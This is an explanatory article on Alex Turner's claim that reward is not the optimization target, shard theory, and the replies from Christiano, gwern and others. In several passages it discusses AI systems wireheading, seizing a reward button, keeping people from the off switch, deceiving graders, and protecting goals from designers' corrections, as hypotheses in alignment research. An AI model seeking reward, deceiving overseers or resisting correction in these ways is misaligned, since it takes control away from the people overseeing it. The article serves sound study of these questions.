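# Shard theory and the claim that reward is not the optimization target: the arguments and their reception since 2022

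## Reinforcement learning, the alignment forums and the beliefs of early 2022

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers call the score the reward. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have long argued about what a program trained this way ends up wanting, and in particular whether it wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that it generally does not. That September, he and Quintin Pope published shard theory, an account of how people and trained agents come to have their values. Both pieces appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early debate about alignment.

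### Reward, policies and credit assignment

Turner's reward essay uses the example of a robot with a camera and an arm, and a person who presses a button whenever the robot drops a piece of trash into a can. Each press sends the training software a reward of, say, 1, and the reward is 0 at all other times. The robot's policy is the rule that turns what the camera shows into a movement. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The weights start out random, so the arm flails. The training algorithm, a separate piece of software, changes the weights based on the rewards and the record of what the robot saw and did.

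People often use "the agent" for both the learning algorithm and the policy, but in the standard setup only the algorithm receives the reward. Vladimir Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, pointed out that a policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, which comes in only between actions, when the algorithm adjusts the policy. A robot trained with a reward button to pick up trash would go on picking it up if someone unplugged the button after training.

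Rewards are also sparse. Suppose the robot crosses the kitchen, knocks over a chair, picks up a bottle and drops it in the can. It receives one reward after several hundred movements, and the algorithm has to determine which of them to strengthen, a problem called credit assignment. The simplest algorithms strengthen every movement in a successful run. Runs in which the chair stays upright receive the same reward, so over thousands of runs knocking it over is not favored over the alternatives. More refined algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward usually follows from a given situation, and strengthen a movement when things turn out better than the estimate. Both kinds can only strengthen what the robot has tried, so a robot that has never touched the button has never been rewarded for touching it.

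Algorithms that learn from past reward alone are model-free. A model-based algorithm also learns to predict the results of actions and uses the predictions to plan. For example, the robot simulates a trip to the kitchen and a trip to the garage, scores the two imagined results and takes the better one. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat model-free trial and error as almost the opposite of planning. If the planner scores imagined results by the reward it predicts, then something like reward does affect the robot's choices. An answer to Turner's question that holds for model-free agents may therefore fail for this one.

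Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to lower a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. They use rewards only afterwards, when they apply reinforcement learning. These rewards come from human ratings, other models or automatic checks such as tests on computer code. Unlike the robot, which begins with no notion of reward, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of writing about reinforcement learning, and about machines that pursue their own reward, before it receives its first reward. Turner wrote in July 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyze what this changes.

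### Wireheading, utility and the two parts of alignment

If the robot can reach the button and presses it itself, it gets the rewards while the trash stays on the floor. Alignment researchers call this wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat push a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward center of its brain. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a software agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that raises the reward the agent observes regardless of what happens in the world, and showed that a reinforcement learning agent would choose to use it. This result follows from their idealized definition of the agent, which always takes the action it expects to bring the most observed reward. It leaves open whether any training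 process would produce such an agent. Brian Tomasik, in an undated essay, suggests that wireheading may be fairly uncommon among animals and artificial minds, but says he has no confident answer.

The worry about wireheading was usually combined with the idea of expected-utility maximization. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is. For each available action, a maximizer multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome if it takes that action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. If a robot values a clean kitchen at 1 and a clean garage at 3, and its chances of cleaning them are 0.9 and 0.5, the totals are 0.9 and 1.5, so it chooses the garage. Alignment writers liked this model because some conclusions follow from it for nearly any goal. For example, a robot can't clean the garage if someone switches it off,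 so a maximizer with enough foresight has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If reward takes the place of utility, the model implies that the robot would take over the reward button and defend it against everyone, including the person who used to press it.

The distinction between outer and inner alignment rests on the question of whether a system trained for high reward will have reward as its goal. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues. They call the training process a base optimizer and what it selects for, such as high reward, the base objective. Training may produce a system that itself pursues goals, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and its goal is the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the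 mesa-objective matches the base objective.

The trash robot can fail in either way. If its software gives a reward whenever the camera shows a clean floor, the robot can earn the reward by covering the lens, and the fault lies in the objective. Mikulik used a maze to illustrate the inner kind of failure. An agent gets a reward for reaching the exit door, which is red in every training maze. The designers then freeze the policy and move the agent to mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent might find the blue doors, break down and walk into walls, or competently make its way to the red objects. In the last case, nothing was wrong with the reward, but the agent still learned a goal its designers didn't intend.

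Mikulik also allowed for avoiding the split through what he called end-to-end alignment, which means finding a way to train the system to have a good goal without requiring the goal to match the reward or the reward to specify the goal. He did not know how this would work in practice. Turner took a similar position three years later.

### What writers believed about reward

In the reward essay, Turner wrote that many people expect very capable trained policies to seek reward, and that textbooks and authorities assert this while "presenting little to no evidence". He has since made the charge more sharply, saying that prominent thinkers in 2022 forecast disaster on the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition. His leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and the best-known pessimist about AI. Some of the texts support this charge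 better than others.

Sutton and Barto write about reward much as Turner describes. They define reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and write that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximize total reward over the long run. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, rewards are numbers that the agent "seeks to maximize". A charitable reader can take these passages as stating a problem, since Sutton and Barto do say that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning *problem*. But they also write that "all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals", and they compare reward to pleasure and pain. Someone who learned the subject from these pages could easily conclude that a trained network wants reward, and that this doesn't need to be shown.

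Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced many people to the alignment problem, supports the charge even more clearly. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and that this has an inherent tendency to end in wireheading as the system grows more intelligent. He based this prediction about real systems on a description of the method.

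Yudkowsky rejected the view that Turner attributes to him. In item 16 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he wrote that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that function that the AI keeps pursuing in new situations. His evidence is human evolution, which selected only for the spread of genes but produced people who use contraception. Items 18 to 20 do discuss reward signals and AIs that seize them, but there he was describing what would happen if training did make an AI pursue its reward signal, which he had just argued it would not. A reward signal is no reliable guide to whether an action was good, he argued, because deceiving or replacing the human operators also yields high reward, so an AI strongly optimizing that signal would be lethal "even if it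 ends up perfectly inner-aligned" on it.

A weaker version of the complaint does hold. In item 19 Yudkowsky wrote that current methods, so far as they work at all, work on paper only for aligning a system to "known direct functions of sense data and reward functions". He thought training could at best point a system towards reward, and argued that this target was deadly. Turner holds that reward should not stand for a goal in the first place. The two therefore disagree about how to think about reward, but in the summer of 2022 they agreed that training on reward does not by itself make a system pursue reward.

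Others had made this point for years. In 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, introduced Hubinger's subject as how a learned model's goals could differ from the goals people used to select it. Mikulik almost anticipated the wording of Turner's later title when he wrote that a reinforcement learning agent's policy does not, in general, optimize for its reward. Humans are optimized *for* replication in the sense that evolution selected for it, but they are not optimizing for it; if they were, many more would donate sperm and eggs. A bottle cap is also the product of much optimization, but it pursues no goal. Turner cites Mikulik in a footnote and says that he goes further, since he denies that reward encodes a goal and doubts that trained agents will strongly optimize any reward signal. In another footnote, he grants that several alignment researchers he had met already had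 the idea, "perhaps not in so many words".

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, approached the question through model-based reinforcement learning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he tried to connect descriptions of algorithms with descriptions of "agents with desires", because he thinks human intelligence develops within a lifetime by model-based reinforcement learning, using learning rules and reward functions that evolution supplied. He remarked there that "even experts sometimes sloppily talk" as if such agents plan towards maximizing future reward. Turner quoted the remark but thought it too charitable. In his view, many experts actually believed this, including Turner himself, who had done a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

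That admission is decent evidence that the confusion existed. So is a later comment under the essay by a reader, Olli Järviniemi, who said he had made the same mistake. Mikulik had also complained in 2019 that people rarely drew the distinction. None of this shows how common the belief was among alignment researchers, the essay's first audience, some of whom had been reading Mikulik and Hubinger since 2019.

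### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong dates from 2009 and hosts essays on reasoning, AI and many other subjects. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical work on alignment, with a restricted membership. Its posts, including Turner's essay, also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Users who have earned more karma cast stronger votes. The Alignment Forum keeps its own score, so Byrnes's *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020), for example, has 48 points on LessWrong and 19 on the Alignment Forum. An upvote may mean that the reader agreed with the post, or only that they thought it worth other people's time.

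When one post links to another, the software adds a pingback, a line under the older post with the title, date and score of the newer one. Links in comments and in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, also produce pingbacks. Pingbacks are a rough measure. Those under the reward essay include attacks as well as endorsements, and one of the attacks, a September 2022 post called "Reward IS the Optimization Target", has a score of minus 2. Essays published on both forums appear twice. Some entries are Turner's own, including posts from 2019 and 2021 that are older than the essay, presumably because he added links to them later.

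In LessWrong's Annual Review, users nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them and vote on which have held up. The review of 2022 posts ran over the winter of 2023–24, with results on February 2, 2024. Authors sometimes review their own posts, as Turner did. Mikulik's essay had gone through an earlier review, and a user who nominated it called its thesis "probably the most important core point" of the 2019 paper.

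Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, was a graduate student at Oregon State University when he appeared on AXRP in 2021. His work until then had been about maximizers. He had devised a way to limit an agent's side effects by penalizing actions that change how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals, and in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* he and his coauthors had tried to prove when the best policy for a goal involves gaining power. But he already had doubts, telling Filan that "objective maximization" seemed an unnatural frame for the properties people want from advanced AI, and that he did not think it described humans very well either. Pope strengthened these doubts. Turner opens the reward essay by crediting many conversations in which Pope challenged his unstated assumptions about alignment, and the two were soon writing about shards, their name for influences on decisions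 that past reinforcement has built and that become active in particular contexts.

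## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* starts by defining a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward of eating pizza, with no pizza, than a pizza that brought no reward. Because the definition depends on what the agent chooses, an agent can meet it without representing reward in its network or searching for ways to get it. Getting a lot of reward isn't enough, since a robot that likes a clean floor also does so when people reward it for cleaning.

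Turner then denies that reward is the optimization target in two senses. First, he predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily", that is, for its own sake and above other things. Second, he thinks a reward function is closer to a training schedule than to a statement of what anyone wants, because reward's actual effect is to change the network. Engineers often read a reward function as a list of how good different outcomes are, with a clean floor worth 1 and a dirty one worth 0, which Turner thinks is usually a mistake. Someone could accept the second claim and still reject the first, by holding that reward is only a training signal but happens to produce networks that value it.

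### What one reward does to a policy

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is a simple example of a policy-gradient algorithm, the family Turner mainly had in mind. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post that goes through the history of these methods, describes its rule as the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action times the observed reward. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that quantity fastest. Written out, the rule is:

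new weights = old weights + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s.

Suppose the trash robot is holding a bottle and can either drop it in the can or leave it on the floor. The policy keeps one score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Both scores start at 0, so each option has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to use the can, and the person presses the button, which gives a reward of 1. For the chosen action, the gradient is 1 minus its probability, or 0.5. For the other action, it is minus that action's probability, or −0.5. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of using the can rises to about 73%.

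If the robot uses the can again and gets another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 82%, and a third time raises it to about 87%. The increases shrink because the policy already favors the action. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives a formula in which, for a given reward, the size of the update is proportional to the square root of 1 − 2P + C, where P is the probability of the chosen action and C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the actions. The square root is 0.71 for the robot's first update and 0.38 for its second.

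The reward enters the rule only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 would have moved the scores twice as far, and a reward of 0 would have left them unchanged. Many versions first subtract a baseline, such as a value function's estimate, from the reward, so that a reward below the baseline makes the action less likely.

Repeated updates can move a policy a very long way. Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, pointed out that many policy-gradient methods can update a network any number of times for the same kind of rewarded event, such as writing about weddings. The optimal policy in such cases almost always puts all its probability on one action. They proposed a variant in which a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed distance from its starting point, and had mixed results with it on neural networks. In a setting this simple, training does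 drive behavior towards whatever earns the most reward. Turner's first claim is instead about what the policy is pursuing when it takes the rewarded action.

Extending the robot example shows why the reward doesn't determine which motive the robot learns. Suppose the score for using the can is the sum of two weights, one that counts when an action puts trash away and one that counts when an action will earn reward. While a person stands by with the button, using the can does both. If both weights start at 0, the gradient is 0.5 for each, so a reward of 1 raises both to 0.5 and the probability of using the can rises to 73% again. The update strengthens both motives equally. A robot with either motive alone would also have used the can and received a reward of 1.

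Suppose the robot faces the choice in Turner's definition, between pressing the button with the trash still on the floor and putting the trash away with nobody there to reward it. Both options score 0.5, so the robot picks each half the time. If the robot had no notion of reward during training, the second weight would have had nothing to respond to and would have stayed at 0, and the robot would put the trash away about 62% of the time. Real networks don't have neatly labeled weights, and their motives depend on what they already represent and what is easiest for them to learn. But the example illustrates Turner's bet in 2022 that agents early in training would resemble the robot with no notion of reward.

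### Pizza, trash and the button

Turner makes the same point without mathematics. In his example, you go for pizza with friends after work and take a bite. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Those were probably about your friends, the shop being close by, getting out your wallet and lifting the slice to your mouth. The reward does not by itself create any thought about reward.

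If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and over many meals you would come to care more about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts this as a route to wireheading, and says that the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward. He adds in a footnote that you would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, and some of those thoughts would be strengthened too.

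Turner suspects that the idea of agents seeking reward is persuasive in large part because of the word "reward", so he replaces it with "cognition-updater". The trash robot's button then becomes a device that changes how the robot thinks. A robot that understands this can see that pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button in future. Turner asks why it would want that, since training has so far strengthened only its thoughts about trash and it has no reason to change its own policy. Pope points out in a footnote that the robot might still want control of the button, to keep people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He calls this power-seeking rather than reward seeking.

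Turner points out that nobody worries that a robot working in a room with blue walls will think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue" and grow up to care about blue walls. He sees no more reason to worry that an early robot will think "if I put this away I'll get reward" and have that thought strengthened from the start. However, a robot might hit the reward button by accident while exploring, and credit assignment would then make it more likely to hit it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

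The human evidence supports Turner's argument less well than the robot story does. He thinks that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and that generally intelligent agents will have weaker, secondary values about it. He also guesses that most people, offered pleasure without the pizza or pizza without the pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. That is nearly the choice that defines a reward optimizer, but it counts against his argument only if pleasure is the brain's version of the reward signal, and he says he doesn't know how the two are related. He calls the human case the strongest remaining evidence that agents might value reward intrinsically, and says the idea can't be dismissed because of it.

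### Convergence theorems

Some mathematical results in reinforcement learning seem to contradict this claim. Convergence theorems give conditions under which an algorithm is guaranteed to find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table estimating how much future reward each state leads to, and repeatedly updates each state's estimate from those of its neighbors. If a state ten steps away gives a reward of 100, and each step of distance reduces a reward's value by a tenth, then after ten rounds of updating that reward is worth about 35 at home. Staying at home for a reward of 1 per step is worth only 10 in total, so the agent sets out for the faraway state.

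Turner points out that if drugs on the other side of the world are rewarding enough, an algorithm covered by the theorem would have you travel there to take them. He argues that people mostly don't go because the theorem's conditions don't hold in real life. Value iteration updates the whole table, including states the agent has never visited. Algorithms that learn from experience get similar guarantees by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A real agent that tried everything even once would soon kill itself, so capable agents will not explore exhaustively, and they will not come to try wireheading that way. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply "even a little".

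The conclusion is a fair reply to anyone who cites the theorems as proof that a trained robot will want to press its reward button. But setting the theorems aside only leaves the question open. An agent can try pressing the button without trying every other action, and a network can apply what it learned in one situation to another it has never seen.

AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a reinforcement learning agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes reward by definition. Turner agrees that it would always kill you and then wirehead forever, unless perhaps its reward never changed. But as far as he knows, no real training process approaches AIXI as its limit.

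### Selecting for reward

A more common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so we should expect agents that try to get it. Turner accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. Like Mikulik and Yudkowsky, he points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, or success in spreading genes, and produced people who do not maximize it. The inference "We select for X, so we get something that optimizes X" fails in at least this one large case. One counterexample can't show how often the inference fails, and Turner limits his claim. He writes that even if his essay were wrong and training did produce reward optimizers, the selection argument alone would be too weak to establish it.

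He also has a reply that doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The same holds for anything else that always comes with reward, so selecting for reward gives reward optimizers no advantage over agents that care about the task.

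Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates this part of the argument in simpler terms and illustrates it with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Ringer at first thought the agent had wanted the coin in training and then, for some reason, wanted the right-hand side. He later found it less puzzling to say that the reward had selected for both "move towards the coin" and "always move right".

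Ringer objects mainly to explaining reinforcement learning as training a dog with biscuits. In that explanation, the dog sits because it likes biscuits, so the biscuit is an incentive. Ringer says that standard reinforcement learning is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever received a biscuit. From the model's side, if it had one, training would be a series of awakenings with no memory, each followed by some actions and then unconsciousness. Its mind would be slightly different each time, and it would never have seen a reward.

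Ringer goes on to say that any goal a model learns will obviously be something other than getting more reward, because the model doesn't see the reward. This claim is stronger than Turner's, and it doesn't follow from the premise. People care about things they never observe, such as what others will think of them after they die, and a model could pursue a reward it has only read about. One commenter on Ringer's post also noted that engineers can feed the reward to the model, though common methods don't.

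The dog-breeding analogy is also misleading because a breeder chooses among finished animals, whereas gradient descent makes many small changes to a single network, and what each change can do depends on what is already there. A LessWrong commenter on *Models Don't Get Reward* warned against thinking of training only as a procedure that outputs some model with a low loss. Turner puts more weight on the process. He expects it to be easier to build on concepts that a network already has. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. He still recommends thinking about selection, mainly to generate possible failures, which one can then check by asking how training would produce them.

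Deception remains a worry under Ringer's rewriting. A common story about language models trained on human ratings is that the model wants reward, people can be fooled into giving it, and so the model learns to fool them. Ringer splits this story into two. In one version, raters reward misleading answers by mistake and training makes such answers more common, with no goal involved. In the other, training happens to produce a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the raters' approval, which gives the model a reason to deceive them. Ringer had thought that a model was certain to game its training, but he came to think it could do so only after training had produced a goal.

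Another of Turner's arguments against the selection objection requires a more sophisticated agent. He expects that by the time a robot is smart enough to understand the button, it will care about something like putting trash away. It will also understand that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that less trash would then get put away, so the robot won't press it. Turner believes people usually don't wirehead for the same reason. They care about their dogs, for example, and don't want to stop caring about them.

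*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025) returned to the subject, and one reader offered a different explanation of why most people avoid drugs. This reader suspected that people avoid them largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime, and that many people would try wireheading if it were reliable. Both explanations fit the fact that most people stay off drugs. They lead to different predictions about what people would do if wireheading were cheap and safe, but there is little human evidence on that case.

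The robot with two weights also shows a limit of the argument from accompaniments. Selection favors one motive over another only when they lead to different actions. Once training includes situations in which the button is within reach, or in which a bad answer scores better than a good one, the robot that seeks reward earns more. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training from human ratings, pressed Turner on this point.

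### Reward functions that mix ends with means

Much alignment work had looked for an objective that would be safe to maximize, on the assumption that a powerful agent would maximize it. On the basis of his second claim, Turner tells researchers to stop, since he doesn't expect to get an agent that maximizes any explicitly specified reward function. He says they should instead ask how to grow good cognition inside the agent, and choose rewards for their effect on it. He mentions reward shaping, the practice of giving extra reward for progress towards a goal, as the clearest exception to the usual view of reward. An engineer who rewards a robot for approaching the can does not think that being near the can is good in itself.

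*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how shaping can go badly wrong. It studies reward functions that mix terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which people want as a means to something else. Its example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to move on has only a small chance of success. Next comes an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay indefinitely, and then a terminal state with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the common state.

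Suppose the large reward is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps to complete a round and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers reward the instrumental state with 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the prize. Completing rounds now earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1, so the policy that maximizes this reward stays there forever. Under the original reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has the same effect once the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

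They also show how such a reward function can arise without anyone intending it. A common way to train a reward model is to ask people which of two short sequences of behavior they prefer, and to assume that they choose by the reward in each sequence. But people also consider what is likely to come next, as when someone chooses vegetables for their health. If people choose this way, and the comparisons are between single steps from the same starting point, then with enough data the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. The training algorithm then uses a measure of how promising a situation is as if it measured how good the situation is in itself.

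This supports Turner's view that the reward functions people use are poor statements of what they want. But Marklund and colleagues, who thank Turner for discussions, favor nearly the opposite remedy. They want to separate ends from means so that the reward function does express people's terminal goals. They quote an older edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, which warned that rewarding subgoals may lead an agent to achieve them without achieving the real goal. That advice makes sense if the reward function is supposed to state the goal. Turner would instead use reward to shape the agent, and would judge a reward function by the agent it produces.

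Their theorems are about policies that maximize the flawed reward, and Turner argues that training need not produce such a policy. In at least one case, though, training came close enough for the flaw to matter. Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key. The reward model had learned to give high scores for climbing the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The agent need not have cared about reward, since training could have strengthened whatever took it up the ladder and kept it there. But a designer who assumed that agents don't maximize reward, and so ignored which behavior the reward function scored highest, would have missed the problem.

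### What Turner changed and withdrew

Turner has made two significant edits to the reward essay. The original version said that reward reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning whatever the network computed just before the reward arrived. On November 15, 2022, he noted that this is not true in general for policy-gradient methods, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In these methods, the gradient points towards any change in the weights that would make the action more likely, whether or not those weights contributed to the agent's taking it. An update can therefore weaken a part of the network that was making the action less likely, or begin to form a new computation. The correction somewhat weakens the claim that training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them. One sentence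 in the essay's passage on the button still uses the old wording.

The second edit, on September 18, 2023, limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, a later algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. In the original text, Turner wrote that he had considered a few model-based setups and thought the key lessons applied generally, although the choice of algorithm would affect which values grew. He also allowed that some algorithm might exist that does train reward optimizers. He has since said that he would expect similar conclusions for model-based methods, and that what matters is probably how much of the agent's computation is search when it acts. In practice, the edit restricted only the first of his two claims, because he had always held that the second applies to any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. The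 pseudonymous writer gwern has used the narrower scope against the essay, arguing that it leaves out the agents people now care about.

Some sympathetic readers would narrow the claim still further. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) restates it as the claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. Its author finds this version more obviously true and less interesting. The post also notes that capabilities researchers are trying to build systems that maximize reward, so they have good reason to look for better methods if today's fall short of the maximum.

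Turner's largest retraction came in the December 2025 post. He had argued that reward seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early. People seem to fit this argument, since they love their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But pretraining has already taught a language model about reward. Turner wrote that he hadn't deeply understood language models in 2022 and had been most comfortable thinking about a robot with a reward button. In the two-weight example, a language model can resemble the robot that has a notion of reward from the start, and training can strengthen its reward-seeking motive along with the others.

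The retraction also weakens the evolution analogy, although Turner doesn't draw this conclusion. For nearly all of human history no one had a concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have produced people who pursued it as a goal. The analogy is still a valid counterexample to inferring goals from selection alone, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen with a model that already has a concept of reward.

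He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, language models may learn from their training text that smart AIs always seek reward, come to see themselves as smart AIs, and act accordingly. Second, getting models to do what people ask has proved much easier than he expected, so it would probably be easy to instruct or train one to put reward first. The third reason follows from the essay itself. If training strengthens what is already in a model, and the model already has the concept of reward, then training can strengthen the pursuit of reward.

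Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. He would count this prediction as wrong if someone published a credible result in which a trained system, without instructions or demonstrations telling it to maximize reward, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time across varied situations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, because Turner classes finding unintended solutions to a task as specification gaming. He also stands by two views that do not depend on this prediction. The first, which he says he should have listed as a separate claim in 2022, is that nothing in the definition of reward makes it the optimization target. The second is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals.

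## The argument that training favors reward-seeking agents

Paul Christiano replied to the reward essay in a July 2022 comment. He agreed that policies trained by reinforcement learning probably don't purely optimize anything. But he thought a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects people to reward than by trying to do the task, with the advantage coming from cases where the two call for different actions. He therefore expected training to find such systems over time.

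### A small advantage, repeated

Some invented numbers illustrate how quickly this could happen. Suppose human graders misjudge a model's answers in 2% of episodes, where an episode is one scored attempt at a task. A policy that does the task well scores 1 in 98% of episodes and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.98. A policy that predicts which answers the graders will mark correct, and gives those, averages 1. Suppose also that each training step multiplies the odds of the reward predictor over the task-doer by exp(0.02), or about 1.02. The odds then grow tenfold every ln(10)/0.02 steps, or about 115, so a reward predictor that starts at odds of one in a million reaches even odds after about 690 steps.

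The calculation holds only if the reward predictor never misjudges the graders. If it guesses wrong in 3% of episodes, its average reward is 0.97, and training favors the task-doer instead. This is why Christiano's claim is about systems that already understand the world well. The reward predictor must also exist to begin with, because training multiplies its odds, and odds that start at zero stay at zero.

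Gradient descent adjusts one network rather than choosing between finished policies, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose the trash robot has two weights, one for putting trash away and one for earning reward, and early training has raised both to 0.5. The robot can put a bottle away, which nobody will notice, or kick it under a sofa, which the person with the button will mistake for a clean floor. It is equally likely to do either. If it kicks the bottle under the sofa and is mistakenly given a reward of 1, that one update raises the weight on reward to 1 and lowers the weight on trash to 0, erasing what training had taught the robot about trash. In the next such choice, the robot goes for the reward about 73% of the time.

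Turner had asked for a mechanistic story of how an AI would come to care mainly about reward. Christiano replied that a model's lower loss is already a strong, mechanistic reason to expect gradient descent to learn it rather than a model with a higher loss. Complications in how gradient descent searches might change the result, but they do not remove this reason. He also thought the essay's reasoning would rule out abilities that models have in fact learned. If gradient descent can't make a network think about reward when it doesn't already do so, it is hard to see how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came to use the meanings of words, since it must have started with simple statistical associations between them.

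Turner had also argued from the observation that people don't seem to maximize reward. Christiano gave this little weight because he doubted that the human brain is purely a reinforcement learner, and he saw no reason why evolution would have made it one. If other processes also shape what people want, the way people treat reward is weak evidence about a network that developers train on reward alone.

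### Turner's reply and the blueberry

Turner's answer was that a policy has to arise before training can strengthen it, and that which policies arise depends on what the agent does. He gave the example of a smart agent that has only been rewarded for raspberries, at 1 each, and is now outside a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. A policy that went for the blueberry would get far more reward. But the agent, like the robot that understands its button, can foresee that the reward would change what it wants, so it stays out of the maze and sticks to raspberries. The algorithm learns only from what the agent has experienced, so the reward of 100 never affects the agent.

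Jacob Cannell, another commenter with an interest in brain-like AI, disputed the example, and it does rest on strong assumptions. The agent has to understand its training and have settled preferences before it has tried much. It also has to control its own exploration, which many algorithms prevent by making the agent act at random some of the time. If the agent acts at random one step in ten and has two ways to turn at each junction, it takes any particular unwanted turn about 5% of the time. A blueberry one turn into the maze would soon appear in the training data. If reaching it took ten unwanted turns in a row, the chance on any attempt would be about one in ten trillion, and Turner's agent could avoid it. Designers who want the agent to learn about blueberries can also start it next to one.

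Christiano's version of the divergence is harder to avoid than the one in a maze because it doesn't depend on this kind of exploration. Graders make mistakes even about ordinary questions, so in the course of its normal work a language model meets cases where the reward doesn't match how well it did the task. A model could still protect its goals by not exploiting the mistakes it notices, but it would have to give up reward repeatedly throughout training. A model that could do this deliberately would also be worrying, because it could use the same skill to keep goals that its designers were trying to remove.

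### Systems that plan for reward

gwern's complaint that the essay leaves out the agents people now care about rests on systems that plan. His main example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a position and estimates the chance of winning from there. Before each move, it also runs a search, playing out possible continuations in its model of the game, using the network to judge the positions it reaches, and passing those judgments back up the tree to the moves available now. The improved estimates then serve as training data for the network.

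Turner denied that reward is the optimization target even here. The search uses estimates that the network learned from past rewards, so the whole system may be pursuing something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He said he would agree with gwern if most of the system's optimization came from a search on the reward signal itself.

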